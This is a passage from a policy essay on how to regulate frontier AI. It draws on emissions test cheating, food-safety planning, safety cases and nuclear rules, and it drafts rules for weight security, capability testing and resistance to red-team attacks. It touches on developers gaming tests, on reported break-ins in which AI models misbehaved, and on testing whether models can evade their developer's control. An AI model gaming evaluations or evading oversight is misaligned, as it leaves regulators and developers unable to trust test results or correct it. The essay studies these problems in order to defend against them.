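One defence is to keep the test secret. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned carmakers that, in addition to the standard tests, it might test any vehicle in conditions they could reasonably expect in normal use (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). A manufacturer cannot program a car to recognise a driving pattern that the manufacturer has never seen. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to know in advance whether they comply, though limiting the test to normal conditions reduces this problem.

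Secret AI tests can be hard to reuse. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could record the questions during the first test and train the next model on them. To prevent this, the tester would need new questions each time or a copy of the model to run on its own machines.

Keeping test questions secret also does not prevent selective reporting. Visitors to Chatbot Arena constantly wrote new questions, yet developers could still gain by submitting many versions of a model. A regulator could require developers to register each version and test run in advance and report every result. It would need to check the register against the developer's computing records, because a developer could still run unregistered tests.

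The West Virginia team that exposed Volkswagen did not need the company's approval or money. New Zealand's private certifiers were also outsiders, but they depended on business from people who wanted their buildings approved. The EU code requires outside evaluators in many cases but normally lets the developer choose them, so an evaluator that wants repeat business may hesitate to report problems. The West Virginia team could also test cars already on sale, whereas outsiders need a developer's permission to test a model it uses only internally.

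Checks during real use can reveal differences that no laboratory test would, but someone has to know how large a difference is normal. Carder, who led the West Virginia team, said the United States had no standard for testing cars on the road, according to West Virginia University (2017). Emissions three to four times the laboratory level would not have surprised him. A gap of 35 times was therefore convincing, but a threefold gap, like that of the truck engines, would have been much weaker evidence. An AI regulator would need a similar baseline for how often safeguards fail in ordinary use, and access to the developer's records to calculate it.

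Regulators can make a test harder to game by adding a second, different test. A 1998 settlement required Detroit Diesel, a truck engine maker, to meet emission limits on a European test as well as the American one, according to the Federal Register. Engines designed around one test tended to do badly on the other, so it was harder to pass both just by tuning engines to the tests.

Employees may know that a company is gaming a test long before any tester finds out. Morriss and colleagues, citing a congressional staff report, write that in July 1991 an independent programmer told the EPA he had been hired to write software for Detroit Diesel that would defeat the emissions test. The government did not take action against the company until 1998. Legal protection encourages people to come forward, but it achieves little if the agency does not investigate. A whistleblower provision in California's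 SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, so it probably would not cover a freelance programmer.

Penalties for deception have to be large enough to deter companies even when the chance of getting caught is small. The truck manufacturers' civil penalty came to about $64 per engine. General Motors had already paid $45 million in 1995 to settle similar charges over Cadillacs. Neither case deterred Volkswagen, which started selling its rigged cars about a decade later. Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties were $4.3 billion, or roughly $7,300 per car, on top of the cost of compensating owners and repairing the damage.

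Penalties for false or misleading statements vary widely between AI laws. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request, or up to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

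## Does requiring a risk management process work better than either?

Requiring a risk management process makes most sense when a regulator can neither name the right safeguard nor measure the result. Studies of factories and juice producers suggest that such rules can reduce common harms, but nobody has shown that they prevent rare catastrophes. A company can also comply by writing a weak plan, unless someone outside the company has the authority to reject it.

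### When the company knows more than the regulator

The standard argument for regulating how companies plan comes from Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*. To prescribe a control, a regulator has to know what will work at every company, which is feasible if companies are similar and their technology is stable. To set a target, it has to be able to measure the harm, or something closely related to it, at a reasonable cost. Crossing the two conditions shows where each kind of rule is practical:

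| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are similar and their technology is stable | Prescriptive or performance-based | Prescriptive |
| Companies differ or their technology keeps changing | Performance-based | Management-based |

Food processing belongs in the bottom right corner because contamination is hard to measure and companies vary a great deal. Meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and perishable products sometimes have to ship before laboratory results come back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that even juice producers making comparable products differ in their fruit, techniques and buildings. So the government made each company write its own plan. The company traces its product from arrival to shipping, identifies the points where it can control a hazard,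 sets a limit at each one and decides what to do if the limit is exceeded.

Requiring a risk management process uses what companies already know about their own equipment and makes them look for problems they might otherwise ignore. A factory may be able to save money by wasting less of a chemical, but never find out because the search costs money. Once the law forces it to search, it has a reason to make the fixes that save money. When a fix costs more than it saves, the regulator may also have to require companies to carry out their plans. Massachusetts's 1989 law on toxic chemicals requires factories to write a plan but not to follow it.

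Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a regulator that does not know which controls work and cannot measure results will also struggle to recognise a good plan. The case for letting companies plan for themselves is that they know things the regulator does not, but this also lets them leave things out. A company gains little by listing a hazard that no inspector would notice and that would be expensive to fix.

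### Does frontier AI meet the two conditions?

Coglianese has since applied the argument to AI with Colton Crum, a computer scientist. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they argue that AI varies too much and changes too fast for regulators to rely mainly on fixed rules. Models differ in their structure, training data and uses, and the harms range from car crashes to biased hiring.

Coglianese and Crum's example of a fixed design rule is a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might stop developers from checking whether it did. The problem with uniform performance tests is that a general-purpose model's harmful outputs may be too numerous to list, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum accept such tests for narrow uses, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes,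 which can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes.

Under the process Coglianese and Crum propose, a developer would document what its system is for, identify possible failures, have testers attack it, and keep monitoring it after release. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could review the plan. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona at night. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have told the company to do more testing in the dark. They would also tighten the requirements for systems with a bad record, if necessary by requiring the developer to get the regulator's approval for its plan.

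Their argument is about AI in general, and it fits frontier developers less well. Only a few companies are frontier developers, and they train similar models in similar data centres, which is why experts could agree on many of the controls for protecting model weights. The case for requiring a process is stronger where the technology changes quickly, as in capability testing, and where nobody can measure the result, as with the total risk of catastrophe.

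Coglianese and Crum also treat the approaches as compatible. A law could require a risk management process and also require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

### What happened to pollution

In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under this requirement with the rest. The plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. In an earlier presentation of the research, Bennear reported that these plants had cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

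The comparison group matters because toxic releases were falling in many places. Massachusetts partly credited its planning law for an 87 percent fall in the state's toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable law. Bennear's method separates a law's effect from a general trend much better, but it still relies on self-reported data from plants, and total pounds do not measure how dangerous the chemicals were.

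*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimates that a broader group of state programmes, including voluntary ones, reduced annual toxic releases by 11 to 15 percent, based on nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years.

It is less clear whether the gains lasted. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* found that the new prevention techniques plants voluntarily introduced between 1991 and 2001 had a large effect that faded within four to five years. Plants that kept introducing new techniques had lower releases in the long run. Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* found that large companies' facilities adopted more of these techniques in states with mandatory planning, so a planning law might help plants keep introducing them. The findings suggest that a plan needs regular renewal, which is a point in favour of the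 six-monthly updates in the EU's code of practice.

### What happened to juice

In 2001 the FDA required juice producers to adopt food safety plans. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated the rule's effect using records of food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in illness in a group the rule covers with the change in a group it does not. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

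The FDA (2001) had forecast that the rule would prevent at least 6,000 illnesses each year. The measured reduction is about 8 percent of that. The forecast was probably too high, but the two figures may not be comparable, because the FDA was trying to estimate all cases and most people with food poisoning never appear in official records. The study ends seven years after the FDA issued the rule, so it cannot show whether producers kept up their efforts in the following decade.

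A more important problem with using this result to support management-based rules is that the juice rule also sets a target. Treatment must kill 99.999 percent of the most resistant dangerous microbe. Minnesota's food code also combines a safety plan with a target, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Treating Juice* (2019). Shops and restaurants that package juice must either reach 99.999 percent under a safety plan or put a warning on the label.

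So the study measured the combined effect of a plan and a target. Meat plants were also subject to both. Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after the plants had to adopt safety plans, but they also had to meet the enforceable salmonella standard described earlier. The frontier AI laws require a plan but set no such target.

### Why these results say little about catastrophes

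Pollution and food poisoning are common enough that companies and regulators can see whether a plan to prevent them is working and correct it if it isn't. Biological attacks, like severe reactor fires, are too rare for anyone to judge a frontier developer's prevention plan by counting them.

Chemical accidents are a closer comparison, but the evidence about them is weaker. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators wrote rules that made companies analyse what could go wrong at their plants. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 percent fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the figure has no comparison group, and the period it covers began five years before the first of these rules (1992) and nine years before the second (1996).

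A risk management process can improve paperwork without improving safety. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe a study which found that British industrial sites with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers more than similar sites, but had no fewer accidents. Most of the research they reviewed was more favourable and found that such systems were associated with lower pollution, though this again concerns something that happens every day.

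Inspections of food companies also found that many plans were inadequate. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants, slightly less than 1 percent of those it inspects. It found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether workers followed the plan, not whether it was adequate. Officials in its two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

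An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that a regulator should get involved early when it is hard to define a good plan in advance, when companies have an incentive to treat planning as a paper exercise, and when there are few enough sites to make this affordable. For example, Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States, which has a poorly funded inspection programme, does not. All three considerations favour advance review for frontier developers, but none of the state AI laws requires it.

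### British safety cases

Britain uses a much more demanding version of management-based regulation for offshore oil and gas. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the existing regulations for imposing solutions instead of setting objectives, and recommended that every operator should have to argue that its installation was safe enough. Regulations introduced in 1992 made this written argument, called a safety case, a legal requirement. In outline, the system works like this:

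1. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident on the installation.
2. It assesses the risks and describes the equipment and procedures that control them.
3. It argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. To reject a further safety measure, it has to show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
4. The regulator examines the case and must accept it before the installation can operate.
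5. The operator has to follow the case, and to revise it when the installation or the evidence changes.

The state AI laws lack the third and fourth steps. Under those steps, an operator cannot simply declare a risk acceptable, because the law sets a test for acceptability and a regulator can reject the operator's argument. The EU's code for AI models comes closer because it requires a detailed justification, but a developer does not need the AI Office to accept it before releasing a model.

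Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, which is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work. If such a disaster would have happened once every 25 years on average under the old rules, there would still have been a 27 percent chance of none in the 33 years since 1993. If safety cases had halved the risk, the chance would have been about 52 percent. Oil and gas leaks are common enough to track, and operators have reported many fewer than in the 1990s. However, Britain also introduced new rules on fires and well design in the 1990s, and its oil production has fallen steeply since then, so safety cases cannot account for the whole decline in leaks.

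A safety case can also become a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who conducted an official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. A developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about its next one.

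### Developers that rewrite their own rules

The main objection to relying on developers' safety frameworks is that developers choose the thresholds and can loosen them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, asserts in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI does not list the changes there, but the companies' published frameworks support at least part of the charge:

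- **April 2025:** OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the competitor. It also stopped treating persuasion as one of the risks its framework tracks.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude sophisticated insiders, shortly before it released the first model to which it applied the standard.
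- **February 2026:** Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, as described earlier.

In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, within six months of another company removing a very similar risk from its framework. A law that lets developers choose which risks to cover would allow both decisions, but the EU's code would not, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks it requires every signatory to assess.

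Some loosening is reasonable. A developer may learn that a safeguard does not work or that a test no longer measures anything useful, and a rule against ever relaxing a framework would force the developer to keep using it. Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors, described earlier, also deserves serious consideration.

The timing of a change can help distinguish a good reason from a bad one. A developer that relaxes a threshold a year before any model is likely to reach it may well be responding to evidence, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if it does so a week before releasing a model that would have crossed the old threshold. California's law does not distinguish between these cases.

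### The "trust but verify" reply

The most developed defence of California's approach comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules. It lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management, and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims.

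On this view, a framework with a lax threshold is still useful because everyone can read it. Publication exposed the changes described above. Without it, perhaps nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the company had excluded insiders from its security standard. If several developers relax the same commitment, a legislature also learns that it may have to make that commitment compulsory.

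But California's law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it requires neither audits nor official approval of frameworks. Singer and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps, saying California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They call the law a first step and say more should follow.

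How convincing this argument is depends on how much time there is to collect evidence before setting limits. Waiting is sensible if the first serious failures are small, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models were, but much less so if the first one could be a catastrophe. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves do not make the argument wrong, but readers should know about them.

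### Audits, and a minimum for every framework

Independent audits of compliance, which Illinois will require from 2028, do not stop a developer from moving its thresholds. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards once a model succeeds in half of its attempts at a simulated cyberattack. A developer whose model succeeds 40 percent of the time would pass the audit without those safeguards. If its next model succeeds 60 percent of the time, the developer could raise the threshold to 70 percent before releasing it and pass again.

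Auditors, like the outside evaluators discussed earlier, may be lenient with the companies that hire them. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the regulator then has to check both whether the company complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes to address weak frameworks by having the federal government set minimum standards for them, though developers would still write their own. The plan covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to cover five areas of risk, including cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. It would also have to define its thresholds by what a model does or how it scores, explain why the chosen tests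 are good enough, and state the conditions for stopping development or release. A developer could therefore no longer delete those conditions, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

ARI distinguishes checking whether a developer follows its framework from checking whether the framework is adequate, which people often confuse. Private organisations could eventually help check compliance, but the government would always assess adequacy itself. The table compares how the three approaches would deal with different failures.

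| What the developer does | Publication only (California) | Audit against its own framework (Illinois) | Federal minimum standards (ARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its framework | Breaks the law, but someone has to find out | The auditor should find it | The examiner should find it |
| Sets a lax threshold | Complies, though outsiders can criticise it | Passes | Fails if the threshold is below the minimum |
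| Loosens a threshold | Complies if it publishes the change and its reasons | Passes under the new version | Fails if the new threshold is below the minimum |
| Overlooks a way its model could cause harm | Probably complies | Probably passes | Fails only if the standards or the examiner cover it |

The last row shows the limit of all three. Meat inspectors could not spot an incomplete analysis without expert knowledge, and AI examiners would need at least as much. ARI wants a permanent team with special powers to hire and pay experts, modelled on the one the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses to supervise the largest banks. At first, government staff would do all the examinations. Private organisations could join only after an official had certified that there were enough qualified ones. Each developer would then have two examiners for each risk, initially the government and a private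 organisation chosen by the developer. In the final phase, both would be private, but the government would assign one of them and still do a share of the examinations itself.

The plan's promise that standards will never fall may be the hardest part to carry out. The government would update standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on developers' best practice, its own technical work and independent research. It could relax a technical requirement when safety methods improved, but only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. Officials would have to compare how much safety the old and new requirements provide, which nobody can yet measure reliably for a general-purpose model. They might keep an outdated requirement because they could not prove that its replacement was as good. Developers might also hesitate to demonstrate a stronger safeguard if they expected it to become compulsory in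 the next cycle, although a company that could afford it might welcome the burden on its rivals.

A fixed cycle will sometimes be too slow, so ARI would also let senior officials halt development or release in an emergency. The federal government already intervenes without published criteria. According to ARI, in June 2026 the government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but if a danger showed up only in ambiguous test results, the government might not have that evidence until the harm had begun.

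## Which form suits which requirement?

Lawmakers can choose a different form for each requirement in a frontier AI law. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer a method for choosing. They place each requirement on a scale from a principle, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, to a rule that prescribes or forbids a particular action. They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail.

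### How specific, and who decides

The first group of questions determines how detailed a rule can be. Policymakers consider how well experts understand the risk, whether a particular action would clearly reduce it, how much legal certainty companies need, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. If experts understand the risk and know how to reduce it, lawmakers can write a detailed rule. Otherwise, a detailed rule may fail to reduce the risk or may cost companies more than necessary.

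The question about companies' interests is harder to use because it can support either form. A company that would rather not spend money on safety seems to need strict rules, but Schuett and colleagues concede that it might also exploit gaps in a detailed rule, which would favour a principle.

The second group of questions determines which body writes the detail. Ideally, that body has the necessary expertise and information, can update the requirement quickly, shares the public's aims and answers to someone who can overrule it. Rules normally become more detailed at each level. For example, a statute might require adequate security, a regulation might specify which attackers a developer has to stop, and a voluntary standard might specify the encryption.

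Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine practices that the UK government had listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. They call the method coarse and say they are quite unsure about many of the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Abstract | Capability thresholds are new, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
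| Capability evaluations and simulated attacks | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | The science is young, and developers know best how to test their own models |
| Reporting to governments and the public | Quite specific | The useful categories of information are clear, and companies have reasons to withhold them |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Details vary between companies, but national security experts already know a lot |
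| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies have established practices, but it is often unclear how to fix a model |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit | Other fields have useful standards, though people can still remove some watermarks |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Experts disagree about priorities |
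| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will change |
| Checking training data | Quite abstract | Nobody fully understands which data create which risks |

The verdict on capability evaluations is the most surprising, because voluntary standards exist to supply detail. The reason for this verdict is that testers have to draw out a model's full ability by giving it tools, trying different prompts or training it further. The best method varies between models, and a developer's own staff usually know it best. A standard procedure could therefore assess one company's model accurately but understate the danger of another's.

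A scale of specificity doesn't show whether a rule specifies an action or a result. Schuett and colleagues group performance-based and management-based rules as less specific alternatives to detailed rules. But "95 percent of test starts must succeed" is very specific, even though it lets the operator choose the means. They also give car crash tests as an example of broad objectives, but the early air-bag tests described above used a dummy of a particular size. So after deciding how much detail a requirement needs, a drafter still has to decide whether to specify the action or the result.

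### Principles first, with close supervision

Schuett and colleagues advise governments to start mainly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and to move towards rules as good practice emerges. They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties supervise developers closely, and that governments urgently build the expertise to do so. A developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, as NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants.

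The state AI laws follow the first recommendation much more closely than the second, because none of them lets an official reject a weak safety framework. Poor results from these laws would not show that the full approach fails.

The advice depends on seven assumptions from mid-2024, and they have held up unevenly.

The assumption that experts understand the risks poorly and that the risks change quickly still looks right. Anthropic's tests did not predict how severely its models would misbehave in the break-ins of 2026. The assumption that developers' incentives differ from the public's is also still sound. Anthropic, for example, cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

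Schuett and colleagues also assumed that many safety practices were new. That is still true of capability testing and misuse filters, but much less true of basic weight security, where experts largely agreed on RAND's first two levels. Their third assumption, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, probably still holds because developers have unrestricted access to their models. But outsiders have contributed more than this assumption might suggest. RAND drew up the security levels, and AISI ran the simulated network attack that showed how quickly models were improving.

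Whether regulators still lack expertise and information depends on the regulator. AISI can test frontier models itself. New York's new office has not started enforcing the state's law, and California's law gives officials summaries of risk assessments but no right to test the models.

The largest developers can still cope with legal uncertainty, as Schuett and colleagues assumed. The state laws' penalties apply only to large companies, which can pay for legal advice. A small company that releases downloadable weights might find a vague duty much harder to deal with.

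The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider judging "significantly easier", but officials in the meat and building cases described earlier could not do it well. If an AI regulator has the same trouble, a principle will do very little to protect the public, because weak compliance will look much like strong compliance. A short list of compulsory controls would then be safer, since an inspector needs less expertise to check them. Schuett and colleagues also say that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

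### When is a detailed rule worth writing?

An older argument concerns cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules with "standards" in the legal sense. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content set before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a legal standard, such as a duty to drive safely, requires. (Technical standards are something else, and often contain very detailed rules.) Rules usually cost more to create, while legal standards cost more each time someone has to interpret one. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

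A detailed rule therefore pays off when enough similar cases arise before it goes out of date. Suppose a rule costs $3 million more to write than a vague duty but saves developers and the regulator $100,000 in legal and expert work on each model release. It would recover the extra cost after 30 releases, which would take a year if five developers each released a model every two months. At that rate, the rule would lose $1 million if it went out of date after eight months and 20 releases, but would save $12 million overall if it lasted five years and applied to 150.

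These figures are invented, but they show why having few developers does not by itself determine which form is better. Frequent releases provide many cases, but the cases also have to be similar enough for one rule to suit them. A rule written for a chatbot may not suit a model that works for hours with its own tools, even if the same company releases that model six months later.

Because there are few developers, it is also practical for an agency to review each model individually. It could examine 30 safety cases a year, whereas it could never examine every car journey. Individual review lets the agency decide what a vague duty requires before a model is released, while a court's interpretation would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

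The savings from choosing a requirement that is cheaper to draft are small compared with the possible harm. If a better-fitting requirement cut the chance of a $1 billion incident by 0.3 percentage points, the expected benefit would be $3 million, equal to the extra cost of writing the rule. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about choosing the wrong requirement than about drafting costs.

### Why nuclear regulation moved the other way

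US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and added performance-based ones later, which seems to contradict the advice to start with principles. Schuett and colleagues point to a difference in expertise. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so early regulators knew more about it than the companies did and could write detailed rules. With frontier AI, most of the knowledge started inside the companies.

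Nuclear analysts also had decades of equipment records, and because reactors stay in service for so long, last year's failure rate is a reasonable guide to next year's. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its model within months. A regulator without such data can still set a numerical target, but has much less reason to trust a calculation showing that a company meets it.

Both paths can lead to performance-based rules, so they are not exact opposites. The NRC moved from requiring specific actions towards requiring specific results. Schuett and colleagues would start AI regulation with duties that specify neither, then add detail. Replacing "keep risk acceptable" with "no more than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests may succeed" would make the law both more specific and more performance-based.

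Fire protection rules for nuclear plants followed much the same path as the one recommended for AI, starting with principles and adding detail later. The rules set broad objectives in 1971 and specific separation distances in 1980, which the NRC wrote only after the Browns Ferry fire. This history supports starting with principles only if the regulator adds detail in response to small failures, without waiting for a major accident.

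Schuett and colleagues also link the NRC's later shift to the failure of detailed rules to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island. That explanation omits the NRC's first response to the accident, which was to impose stricter training requirements and add inspectors.

### A binding goal with accepted ways to meet it

Lawmakers can combine the two forms by making a goal binding and publishing officially accepted methods of meeting it. A company that wants certainty can use an accepted method, while one with a better method can try to prove that it meets the goal.

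The NRC does this through regulatory guides, which describe methods its staff consider acceptable. Following a guide is optional, and the agency will accept another method if it supports the findings required to grant or continue a licence. The NRC notes that following a guide simplifies approval, because its staff have already judged the method acceptable.

The European Union goes further with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model that meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the obligations that standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers of the riskiest models can rely on the code of practice or an adequate alternative.

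A code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The original EU AI Act let the Commission approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed that power in July 2026 on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate.

This design has two weaknesses in the EU. The first is delay. The EU postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes some hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The second is that when a goal is as vague as "adequate" cybersecurity, the people who write the standard may in practice decide how much security the public gets. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the Act's requirements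 as "result-oriented" and leaves the technical solutions to industry-driven standards.

### How optional methods become compulsory

A regulator can make an accepted method binding by a formal decision. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* explains that the agency can make a guide a condition of a particular licence, and that it commonly does so for companies licensed to use radioactive materials.

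It can also happen without any decision. Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, interviewed 135 people, including officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners, about US agency guidance in eight areas of regulation. Companies often felt that they had to follow guidance that was legally optional, for four main reasons:

- they needed the agency's approval for something valuable and could not afford a delay;
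- the agency monitored them constantly, so they wanted its goodwill for the day they made a mistake;
- their compliance staff had career reasons to stay on good terms with the agency;
- fighting an accusation would cost a lot, even if they won.

Parrillo does not blame this on officials trying to get around the law. Agencies also have respectable reasons to refuse exceptions. If a company gets special treatment, its competitors will complain, politicians and journalists may suspect favouritism, and each exception prompts more requests.

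Several of these pressures would probably be strong in frontier AI. A few large companies compete closely and will deal with the same officials for years, and a developer delayed by a month could lose its lead. In the EU, a developer that rejects the code has to justify its own approach to the authority that can fine it, so most will probably find it easier to do what the code recommends.

Having nearly every developer adopt the same accepted method may be good for weight security, because the control then protects nearly every model. It is worse for capability tests, which can stop being useful within a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally lets licensees keep using an old guide after it publishes a new version. This is reasonable for reactors, but the same policy for AI could leave a developer relying on a test that is no longer informative. An AI regulator could avoid this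 by giving each accepted method an expiry date while keeping the goal in force.

Parrillo would fix inflexible guidance by having the agency explain every exception in writing and offer it to anyone in the same position. This takes staff time, and decisions slow down if senior officials have to approve each one. With so few frontier developers, the workload should be manageable. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a public explanation of why one company is allowed to use a different security control could help a thief. The regulator might have to publish a brief summary and share the details only with the other developers.

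### Four requirements in draft

The drafts below are illustrative. Each one follows from four questions about the requirement:

| Requirement | Is good practice known? | Can anyone measure the result? | What would a failure cost? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Mostly, for attackers weaker than leading states | Partly, through staged thefts | Nobody can recover a stolen copy | Security inspectors and skilled test teams |
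| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes for fair procedure, only briefly for the choice of test | A score is measurable, but a model's full ability is not | A dangerous model may go out without safeguards | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Misuse safeguards | It changes with each generation of models | Partly, by the effort a bypass takes | Perhaps little if the developer can act within hours, much more if the weights are public | Outside testers and people with access to usage records |
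| Incident reporting | Yes | Late reports are easy to count, missing ones are not | Others learn of a danger too late | Auditors with access to records, and employees |

**Weight security.** *The developer must make it unlikely that a criminal group or a single employee could copy a frontier model's weights. It must keep the weights on central servers, allow access only through a restricted interface, and have two authorised people approve every transfer. It must also use the other controls on the regulator's list, or substitutes that the regulator has accepted as equally effective. Each year, a team that the regulator chooses must attempt a theft, and the developer must repair any weakness it finds within 30 days.*

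This draft sets a prescriptive minimum because a theft is irreversible and experts broadly support the listed controls. The opening goal covers routes to theft that the list omits. If a test theft succeeds, the developer gets a repair deadline instead of an automatic fine, so a missed target leaves time to act, as the NRC's approach requires. The draft does not require developers to stop the best state hackers, since experts still disagree about how to do that. This is a serious gap, and the regulator would need the power to extend the requirement to stronger attackers later.

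**Dangerous-capability evaluation.** *Before releasing a frontier model, and every three months while using one internally, the developer must find out whether it can give serious help with a biological or chemical attack, carry out a major cyberattack or evade its developer's control. It must run the regulator's current tests and any others it needs to discover the model's full ability. It must register every run in advance, report all results and computing budgets, and give testers whom the regulator chooses at least 20 business days of access. Each of the regulator's tests expires after six months unless the regulator renews it.*

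The procedure is prescriptive, but the developer is still responsible for drawing out its model's abilities. Schuett and colleagues would be wary of compulsory tests, even temporary ones, because a common test may suit some models badly. The requirement to run other tests is meant to address this, although "full ability" is a hard standard to enforce. Outside testers would provide some evidence, and if they got much better results from a model than its developer had reported, the regulator could ask why. When a test expired, the developer would still have to find out what its model can do.

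**Misuse safeguards.** *Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its safeguards must withstand 400 hours of work by a skilled team trying to find a reliable way to obtain dangerous help. If anyone finds such a method, the developer must block it or withdraw the capability within 72 hours. A developer that will be unable to withdraw a model must pass the test before release, against a team that can alter the weights.*

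This requirement is performance-based, so it does not specify a technique. Schuett and colleagues give a good reason for leaving the technique open. Developers had relied heavily on training models to refuse harmful requests, but by 2024 some research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required refusal training would have favoured the older method. The 400-hour figure is a placeholder, and a regulator would need results from earlier tests to choose a defensible one.

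The EU has already combined a required result with optional techniques in its 2026 ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The law lists possible safeguards, such as data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. For systems not intended to make such images, the safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The law does not define "sufficiently" numerically. Whether a system is open-source also affects which corrections are considered reasonable after someone gets around the safeguards. The draft above is much stricter and could in effect ban the open release of models above the threshold. A legislature that wanted that result should debate it directly instead of leaving it to a testing rule.

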